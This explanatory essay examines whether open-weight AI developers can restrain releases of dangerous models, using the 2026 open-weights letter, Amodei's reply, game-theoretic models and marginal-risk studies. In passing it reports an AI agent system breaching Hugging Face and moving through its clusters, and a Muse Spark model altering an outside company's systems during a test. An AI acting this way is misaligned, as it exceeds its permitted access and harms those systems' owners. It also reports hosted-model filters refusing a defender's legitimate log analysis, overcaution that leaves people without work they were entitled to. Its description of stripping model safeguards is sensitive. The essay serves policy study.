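# Can open-source AI communities restrain themselves, and would other developers follow?

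## The question, the terms and the parties to the debate

Open-weight AI models are models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude instead run on hardware that their developers control, and users reach them through a website or an app. A developer who publishes a model's weights lets researchers and businesses use and adapt it freely, but can no longer stop people from using it for serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or working on a biological weapon.

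Some developers therefore leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, delay a release, or keep their strongest model to themselves. These measures are self-restraint when no law requires them. The difficulty is that many other people build, copy and alter models, and any of them can publish what the restrained developer withheld.

### What publishing the weights changes

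Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and gradually adjusts these numbers to improve its outputs. The file containing the resulting weights is, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone who has the file and adequate hardware can run it without the developer's knowledge. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models require specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device.

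The developer of a closed model can control how it is used because every request passes through the developer's own computers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and can shut down accounts. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) favours open release but accepts that closed developers measurably lower risk by watching for malicious use, cutting off unauthorised users and preventing fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) that would unlock dangerous abilities.

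A developer loses these controls when it publishes a model. It cannot monitor what happens on other people's machines, and it cannot recall the model if a dangerous ability comes to light, because others already have copies. It also cannot prevent modification, so a user who dislikes the model's refusals can train them away. A closed developer could give up the same controls, but it has a commercial reason to keep them because it sells access to the model.

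"Open-source" and "open-weight" are not quite synonyms, though people use them loosely. An open-source model in the strict sense comes with its code and training data, or at least enough information for others to study how it was made. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that a weights-only release can leave the data and development history opaque. The weights matter most for misuse because they are all a user needs to run or alter the model. The missing data also matters for judging restraint, because when a developer claims to have filtered its training data but publishes only the weights, others largely have to take its word.

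### The forms that self-restraint takes

A developer or a community can hold back at almost any point between collecting the data and hosting the finished file:

- filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material;
- training in refusals, so that the model declines harmful requests;
- hardening safeguards so that they withstand later training or editing (tamper resistance);
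- testing for the worst case before release, for instance by malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model for harm to see how capable it becomes;
- publishing a weaker model and keeping the strongest one closed;
- delaying a release, or staging it so that a small group gets access first and public weights come last;
- supplying separate filters, programs that check prompts and outputs, to whoever deploys the model;
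- writing licence terms that forbid certain uses;
- moderating at the host, where the site that stores models removes an upload or makes users request access.

These measures depend on different people. The developer completes data filtering before anyone else touches the model. A separate filter works only until the person who downloaded the model switches it off, and a licence restrains only people who respect it or fear the consequences of breaking it. AI Frontiers also includes safeguards well beyond the developer: social media companies moderate content, and synthetic biology firms control the precursors of weapons. These safeguards affect how much developers' own restraint matters, though they are not examples of it.

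### Who is inside, and who would have to follow

The open-weight community has no formal membership. It includes companies that publish models, non-profit research groups such as EleutherAI, hosting platforms (above all Hugging Face, where developers most often post and download models), and a great many people who adapt what others have built. Here, an insider is anyone who accepts a given norm of restraint, and an outsider is a developer not bound by it.

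A single company can release both open-weight and closed models. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* reports that Meta launched its flagship Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, then released the smaller Muse Glimmer with open weights in August and promised to release Spark's weights too. OpenAI published open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its best systems closed. It therefore makes more sense to ask which norm covers a particular release than to sort firms into open and closed camps.

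Among developers outside the open-source communities, closed laboratories have the most capable systems. Newsroom America reports that in October 2026 the top eight models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed. A closed laboratory can offer an ability that open developers withhold and still control who gets it. Following the open developers would therefore mean limiting that ability in its own service or offering it only to users it has vetted. If the laboratory does not follow, the harm is real but partly reversible, because it can still close accounts and change the model.

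An open-weight firm that has not accepted the norm poses a harder problem, because following it means not publishing. If the firm releases a model of comparable ability, it undoes everyone else's restraint, and it cannot recall the model if it later changes its mind. Many of the firms that matter here are Chinese. Hedlin lists the Chinese models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. Americans use such models heavily. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites a congressional report's figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter (tokens are the chunks of text that models process) went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes other services and models that companies run on their own machines. Chinese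 firms may also keep rules of their own, or share some with Western developers and reject others.

Independent modifiers change published models instead of training their own from scratch, and they often post the results, which are called derivatives. For them, following the norm means leaving a model's safeguards in place, or at least not publishing a copy without them. MacCarthy (2026) observes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that removing safeguards can take minutes. One public copy serves everybody who wants it, so the norm would need nearly universal compliance. There are many such modifiers. By August 2025, AI Frontiers had counted more than 38,000 derivatives of the French company Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts do not separate ordinary adaptations from models with their safeguards removed.

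### The letter and the reply

The argument over release became a public dispute in July 2026, when some officials in the Trump administration suggested they might restrict Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy describes the idea as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, that is, training other models on their outputs. *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that more than 200 startups wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose a ban. A letter from better-known signatories followed on 24 July.

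That letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories at first. It had 77 when Anthropic replied three days later, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models, promoted it, and Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and EleutherAI signed. OpenAI and Google joined over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Z.ai (which makes GLM), Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and DeepSeek are not on the list.

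The letter's signatories call the risks of open weights "real and distinct", and accept that a released model is beyond its developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they deny that prohibition is the right response. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a broad community of researchers will find and repair flaws that a single company would miss. They add that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask government to provide computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". No signatory promises in the letter to hold anything back.

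Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a post on the company's site. He wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest worry is an authoritarian government having stronger AI than the United States, and he thinks whether weights are published is irrelevant to that danger. His lesser worry is that models will be misused for cyber or biological attacks, or will be badly aligned. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, whatever country they come from, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the model. In his view, a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about this, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the source of the danger.

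Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He conceded that the testing would have to be global to work, which means the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons was possible because China has an interest in it too.

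The two sides are closer than the summer's headlines implied. Both oppose a ban, and both accept that released weights cannot be recalled. Neither expresses much trust in voluntary restraint. The signatories rely instead on the spread of defensive ability, while Amodei relies on compulsory tests.

### Whether defenders need open models

Amodei and the signatories clearly disagree over who gains more from wide access. The signatories could point to a recent intrusion at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published eight days before the letter, describes how an autonomous AI agent system carried it out from start to finish. A malicious dataset let the system run code on one of the company's machines, and from there it collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the incident involved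 its own models, which it had been evaluating.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because a file full of real attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own servers and completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials and attack data never left the company's systems.

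This is good evidence that filters on hosted models can block a legitimate defender at a bad moment, and that an open model can get round the problem. But it is a single case, and Hugging Face concluded only that defenders should keep a capable model ready on their own machines. It wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could presumably remove much of the difficulty by vetting defenders and loosening the filters for them. The episode also complicates the case for restraint in open models, because GLM-5.2 was useful precisely because it would work with exploit code. If Z.ai had filtered that material out of the training data to hinder attackers, Hugging Face might have lost the help too.

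Amodei offers a counterexample from biology. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas defence takes years even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme for Covid-19 showed. If he is right about biology and the signatories are right about software, a sensible community would hold back different things in the two fields. Amodei wants testing to settle the matter.

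### Concentration of power

Another argument for open release does not depend on whether it helps defenders. According to Newsroom America's summary, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest case for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent an indispensable technology from a few firms and can neither inspect nor alter it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in an essay in August 2026. On this view, self-restraint also does harm, because a community that always publishes a step behind the best closed models keeps everyone dependent on the companies that own those models.

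Amodei addressed this in a post on X on 15 August, as reported in Ma (2026), *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers spend more resources on building them. He thought open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He also thought that courts and other institutions can restrain companies, and that the right rules could leave room for open models. AI Frontiers partly concedes his point about cost, since it allows that only a few well-funded firms may be able to train frontier models. The two sides still disagree about how much freedom a person gains from owning a copy of a model that only a rich company could have made. A hospital that wants to keep patient data in-house may gain quite a lot.

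### Rules for those who never agreed

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks that voluntary measures leave out the developers who matter. He noted in August 2026 that the American government's new review of advanced models, itself voluntary, apparently excluded open-weight ones. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had accessed and altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. He found it hard to defend a policy that would excuse that version from the same scrutiny because its weights were published.

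The usual objection to safeguards on open models is that they are pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave them out. The reply is fair but incomplete, because closed developers, unlike open ones, can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account.

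MacCarthy also argues that models that fail a review must be banned, and that a ban is more enforceable than people suppose. Most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would not stop someone who already has a copy and a powerful enough machine, or a host abroad. MacCarthy acknowledges the gap for foreign hosts and developers, and proposes to address it by negotiating an agreement with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

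Others worry more about restrictions than about open models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is that restrictions would damage innovation and liberty. AI Frontiers would permit open release by default and require solid evidence of harm before any restriction. In August 2025 it saw little sign that open models had raised catastrophic risk above the existing baseline, but newer models have made that claim about marginal risk more contentious. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

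Both sides of the debate have financial interests in it. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting government to eliminate their open-source competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, was milder in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the safety views are sincere, but he also sees companies whose business is threatened by cheaper models. On the open side, Nvidia sells the chips on which downloaded models run, and Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it little and hurts rivals who charge. These interests don't make either side's arguments false, but they are a reason to prefer measurements to declarations.

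By the end of 2026 no party to the debate had changed its position much. In late September Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Guillaume Princen, its head of international business, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation replied, in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, that both open and closed models have vulnerabilities, and that visible vulnerabilities are easier to fix. Congress was as concerned about China as about safety. The November report that Uren describes warned of dependence on Chinese open models and urged the United States to build up its own, though he found it vague about the specific security risks. Democrats won both chambers that month, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy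 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) judged it still unclear what they would do about AI.

### Two questions

Much of this debate conflates two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether restraint works inside the open-weight community, which depends on whether developers hold back dangerous abilities, whether their safeguards last once the files are public, and whether hosting platforms enforce the rules they announce. The second is whether outsiders would match that restraint, ignore it or undo it. Independent modifiers are relevant to both, since how easily a safeguard can be removed depends on the release, while whether anyone removes it and shares the result depends on the modifiers. A favourable answer to one question would not settle the other. Even a tamper-proof model protects little if a rival publishes an equally capable one without safeguards a month later.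 A rival's cooperation likewise achieves little if a stranger can strip the original model's safeguards in minutes.

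## Models of restraint among many independent developers

When any one of many developers can publish a dangerous model, the developer with the most favorable view of publishing it decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem and gave it a simple mathematical form in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, every member of a group wants to serve the common good, and each can take an action that affects everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value, V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is positive. If V is negative, most of the group will usually see that, but the action will still be taken if even one person misjudges it as positive.

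Publishing weights fits this description well, and, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out, the step is irreversible.

### The arithmetic of the curse

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. The probability that one person acts by mistake is then p = 1 − F(−V), and the probability that at least one of N people does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value V is −1, p is about 16 percent. With four people, the chance of a mistaken release is about 50 percent, even though nobody is greedy or reckless and the errors average zero. A larger group makes the average estimate more accurate, but release depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value as the group grows.

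Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of releasing a particular dangerous model. The table gives the probability that all of them refrain. In the middle column, they decide independently. In the last column, they all follow one shared judgement, such as a published test result, half the time and decide independently the other half.

| Developers able to release | Independent decisions | Shared judgement half the time |
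|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 77% |
| 20 | 36% | 65% |
| 50 | 8% | 51% |

For 50 independent developers to have a 90 percent chance of joint restraint, each would have to cut its probability of release to about 0.2 percent. Repeated decisions reduce the chance of joint restraint just as additional developers do. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of releasing at each of five decisions, there is an 8 percent chance that none of them ever releases.

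If each developer had a 5 percent chance of releasing a model and they all always made the same judgement, the chance that none would release it would be 95 percent, however many developers there were. But a community whose members all value openness may also share an error in judgement, which could raise their shared chance of release well above 5 percent.

The number of capable developers matters just as much. High training costs help restraint by keeping that number low, but they do little to limit how many people can modify an existing model. If a thousand people can strip a model's safeguards, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing the result, the chance that none does is about 37 percent.

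### Ways of lifting it, and an objection

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group no longer acts too often. They could pool their evidence first. They could also adjust their estimates as sensible bidders do in auctions, who offer less than they think an item is worth because winning suggests that they have overestimated it. A developer would likewise estimate the value of a release on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one worked case, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person should act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 when two people can act, and 1 when four can. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, accordingly objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents.

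Another remedy is to vote and obey the result. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate a difficulty with the example of five countries that could each alter the climate. Four agree to accept a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see an argument for excluding the fifth country from the vote, which seems fair, but it could still act alone. Similarly, an open-weight developer that rejects the norm could still release its model. Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member could block a good release.

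The standing objection to restraint is that mavericks began much of what people now count as progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* centres its case against conformity on the same point. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older societies may have been too deferential to begin with. The objection is strong for ordinary models, where release does good and it is useful that somebody will go ahead, but much weaker for a model that would help someone build a pathogen, since the harm from one bad release could outweigh the good from many others.

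### When restraint is a best reply

The curse affects even altruists. Companies also have selfish reasons to publish, since it can bring them users and reputation and put pressure on rivals, so it helps to work out when a self-interested developer would hold back. The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study.

Let b be the developer's private benefit from release, h the weight the developer gives to the harm that follows once the ability is public, and q the probability that someone else publishes an equivalent if the developer does not. Releasing yields b − h. Holding back yields −qh, because the harm still occurs with probability q. The developer therefore holds back if b < (1 − q)h.

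When b = 2 and h = 10, a developer refrains if q is 0.5, because release adds an expected harm of 5 for a benefit of 2. If q is 0.9, release adds an expected harm of only 1, and the developer publishes. The decision switches at q = 0.8. A developer can therefore go from refraining to publishing because it has changed its mind about what others will do, even if it cares just as much about harm.

This makes restraint fragile when there are many developers. If each of the others has an independent 5 percent chance of releasing, q passes 0.8 once there are 32 of them. A developer who would have held back among fewer others now publishes, which raises q to 1 for everyone else. But if all the developers trust each other to hold back, q is near zero and nobody wants to release first. General restraint and general release are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no developer gains by being the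 only one to change course. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same structure. When players must always play safe or always play unsafe, unsafe play is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 percent, and safe play is the only one if it is above 92 percent. Between those levels, both are equilibria.

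A credible pledge can therefore change behaviour by lowering q, even without a penalty. It does nothing about a low h, which is probably the more serious problem. Misuse mostly hurts strangers, so a developer may count little of the harm. If the total harm is 100 and the developer counts a tenth of it, h is 10, as above. If it counts a hundredth, h is 1 and it publishes even when nobody else would. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that weak liability lets a laboratory leave such harm out of its calculations. Commey also describes the opposite failure, in which a laboratory that earns its revenue from controlled access may withhold more than society would want because it ignores what defenders lose.

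### What a delay is worth

Often an equivalent is almost certain to appear, so restraint only delays the harm. Suppose the equivalent will appear in T months and the ability, once public, does d of harm per month. Holding back then avoids dT of harm, so it is worthwhile if the benefit given up, b, is less than dT. With b = 2 and d = 0.5, the delay has to exceed four months. If defenders use each month of warning to prevent a further 0.25 of later harm, the break-even point falls to about 2.7 months.

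Commey reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that, on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The time a particular attacker needs to get hold of a model is a separate measure, and Commey's main point is that it differs greatly from person to person. A state agency can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. A small hospital's security team may be unable to do any of these, so withholding a model can delay the defender for longer than the attacker.

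In Commey's model, attackers and defenders find substitutes for a withheld model at constant rates. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. If the model is equally useful to both, each group's expected gain from release is that usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would not yet have found a substitute, e^(−rate × time). After one year, the gain is 0.39 of the model's full usefulness for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes, so they gain nearly all of it. Restraint therefore works best against opportunistic attackers, and whether it justifies what defenders lose depends on how much damage those attackers could do.

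Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release of open weights with safeguards is best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent, and immediate release of open weights with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. When the ranges widen from the narrowest set to the widest, the share of cases in which controlled access is best rises from 8 percent to 32 percent.

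Safeguarded release does well partly because Commey assumes that sophisticated users can strip the safeguards but that they still deter many casual users. In the baseline, safeguards prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. That figure seems too high if casual users can download a copy from which someone else has already removed the safeguards.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a firmer conclusion in favour of staged release. In their game, a laboratory chooses when to give its model to a defender and an attacker, who race to patch or exploit software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides the same model leaves the defender at that disadvantage. Giving it to the defender first makes the defender more capable than the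 attacker, and this works better than either immediate release or a permanent embargo. Their estimates of what successive models can do come from a panel of language models.

The result depends on the attacker staying a generation behind until the public release. Commey drops that assumption, so an early-access period helps only if the chosen defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. The probability of this is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)), where μ is the defender's deployment rate, λ is the attacker's substitution rate and τ is the length of the period in years. At Commey's baseline rates, a one-year period succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited period would barely improve on that.

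### Races between developers

Pressure to finish first can lead developers to cut precautions well before anyone decides about release. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

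If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams. Suppose μ = 2 and e = 1, which means each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two teams would then take full precautions, but five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster would be 60 percent. Halving the enmity would lower the five-team risk to 20 percent.

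The risk increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same values, it rises from zero to 33 percent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Open publication supplies this information, though Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technology to reduce enmity. Their model assumes a single prize for whoever finishes first, so it describes frontier laboratories better than the many open-weight developers who publish some months behind the leader and have no prospect of winning such a prize.

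*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows that restraint depends heavily on what laboratories share. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, all of them work from the same frontier and none can gain a lead. With three laboratories, the share of effort going into research then falls to 0.06 percent, the level they would choose together, compared with 0.33 percent if only the contest between them disappears. Universal publication is an ideal case, and one company posting its weights while its rivals keep their findings private falls far short of it.

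Fear of disaster can restrain firms without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A disaster would end both firms' profits. In the model, evenly matched firms pause when their systems are only slightly more capable than existing safety methods can handle, and race when their systems are far more capable than that. Restraint is therefore easier to start early. But faster safety research does not rule out a race.

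*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leader who stops alone will be overtaken in about twelve months. This estimate depends heavily on the calibration, which sets the follower's initial catch-up time at twelve months. The paper's more interesting result is that after two years of compliance with a mutual pause, the catch-up time has fallen below six months, leaving the parties less time to respond to a breach.

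### Commitments and sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* whether developers in a race could bind themselves to work safely. In their model, two developers compete over many rounds. Safe work costs money, while unsafe work costs nothing and is faster. The winner takes a large prize, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, there are three ranges of risk. Below a 33 percent chance of disaster, the group does better when everyone rushes. Above 78 percent, developers learn to be safe without help. Between the two, everyone would be better off if all developers worked safely, but developers who copy whoever is doing well drift towards unsafe work.

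Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to work safely. A promise takes effect only if both sides make it. If one developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can punish it by slowing its development, though a developer that punishes another also slows itself somewhat. Developers who never promised can take risks without being punished.

In a simulated population of 100 developers, this arrangement improves outcomes in the middle range of risk. It also leaves room for useful risk-taking when risk is low, which punishing every unsafe developer would suppress. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers keep their promises, punish cheats and work unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit. Sanctions need to slow the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. When they slow both equally, some developers promise safety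 and break their word. Punishment by an institution works similarly, and weaker penalties help less.

The findings apply only partly to open weights. A host can delete the uploads of a developer who breaks the rules, and a cloud provider can cut off a company's access to computing power, but nobody can slow down an anonymous person who has already modified a model. In the theoretical model, a disaster also ruins the reckless developer. Misuse of published weights mostly harms other people, so a developer may act as though the risk were close to zero even when the risk to the public is high. Liability could restore some of the incentive to be careful.

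Another difficulty is that signatories respond to a developer who refuses to commit by working unsafely themselves. This makes sense in a race between two, but if there are fifty developers and the unsafe act is publication, one refusal could lead all the signatories to publish. Han and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold with more players. *To regulate or not* (2019), which sets out the many-team version of the underlying race, adds a chance that unsafe developers will be found out and lose their market. That penalty would affect a company with customers but would have little effect on a hobbyist.

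### Holding back for commercial reasons

Several models from 2025 and 2026 leave out danger and treat openness only as a competitive choice. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a firm decides in each period whether to publish its AI model irreversibly or keep it closed, with the option to publish later. A larger quality lead over open rivals favours staying closed. A firm with little or no lead therefore has less to lose by publishing and so is a likely candidate to undo a leader's restraint.

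*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes an incumbent that either limits its openness early on, so that a later entrant cannot learn enough to take its customer, or gives up the customer and opens fully. In the final period, both firms choose maximum openness because they have no future business to protect. Such restraint lasts as long as the commercial reason for it, regardless of what the AI model can do. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), developers adjust how open their models are in response to the legal definition of "open source". A firm could therefore meet the definition, or stay just short of it, for reasons unrelated to safety.

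Restraint by open developers may also change how fast closed laboratories move. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, an informal forum analysis, assumes that a closed firm earns money from the gap between its model and the best free one. On that assumption, a better open model reduces the reward for training the next closed model, so restraint by open developers gives closed laboratories more reason to hurry. The analysis covers only revenue, though, and a closed firm might equally speed up because open rivals are catching up.

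There is also unlikely to be a simple formula for which developers will publish their work. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a winner-takes-all race in which firms can open their work fully or partly. It proves that deciding whether a stable, non-trivial combination of all-or-nothing choices exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method can settle the question quickly in every case.

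### Ostrom's conditions

Communities sometimes govern themselves where simple models predict failure. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the long-lasting systems tended to meet, but an open-weight community meets few of them fully.

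| Ostrom's condition | Open-weight community |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Unmet: anyone can download, modify and publish |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | Possible: rules can differ by model and type of danger |
| Users can help change the rules | Partly met: developers can, but possible victims of misuse have little say |
| Monitoring by users or people answerable to them | Partly met: public uploads are visible, private use is not |
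| Penalties that start small and increase | Partly met at hosting platforms, absent elsewhere |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Informal, and no forum covers everyone |
| Freedom from the state to make their own rules | Largely met where restraint is voluntary |
| Layers of organisation, for large systems | Weak: no layer binds developers across borders |

The comparison with fisheries is weakest on penalties. A fisherman who takes too much one week leaves most of the fish in the sea. The neighbours notice and impose a small fine, which works because they will all meet again. Publishing a dangerous set of model weights destroys everything the community was protecting in a single act. A later fine can't undo the release, and the person responsible may never return to the community.

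Ostrom's conditions fit better where a breach does limited damage and people have reputations to lose. If a regular uploader posts misleading model descriptions or ignores a host's labelling rules, the host can issue a warning, then remove some privileges, then close the account. A community could govern such conduct for a long time and still fail to prevent the single release it most feared.

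## What one more open release adds: the marginal-risk argument and its measurements

The marginal risk of an open release is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other technologies. A model that explains how to grow a virus adds little if an older model or a textbook explains it equally well. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, noted a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. Marginal-risk analysis is meant to establish whether an equivalent already exists and, if not, how close the nearest alternative comes, whereas game-theoretic models of restraint assume some probability that another developer will publish an equivalent.

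### Six steps, applied to software flaws

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure based on threat modelling in computer security. One of its examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

1. Identify the threat. Analysts name the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources those people have. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
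2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already use fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also have a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, run the same detection tools on their own code, and pay outsiders to report bugs.
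4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. They also doubted that monitoring would make closed models much safer here, since looking for flaws is often legitimate work.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access than attackers to their own systems.
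6. State the assumptions. The analysis holds only if defenders keep their better access to the leading tools and invest in using them, and if stronger models do not upset the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model lets someone with no skill make them of a particular person on an ordinary laptop, and there were already victims. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models but feasible to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to making these images. Restraint by hosting platforms would therefore be more useful here than restraint by the original developers.

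They then assessed seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four, on spear-phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biosecurity study, for instance, showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet.

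Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study may still be right, and that a lack of evidence for marginal risk does not show that the risk is low. Academics at Princeton and Stanford led the work, and their co-authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. The authors wrote in a personal capacity. They acknowledged that their procedure cannot weigh a release's risks against its benefits and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

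### The choice of baseline

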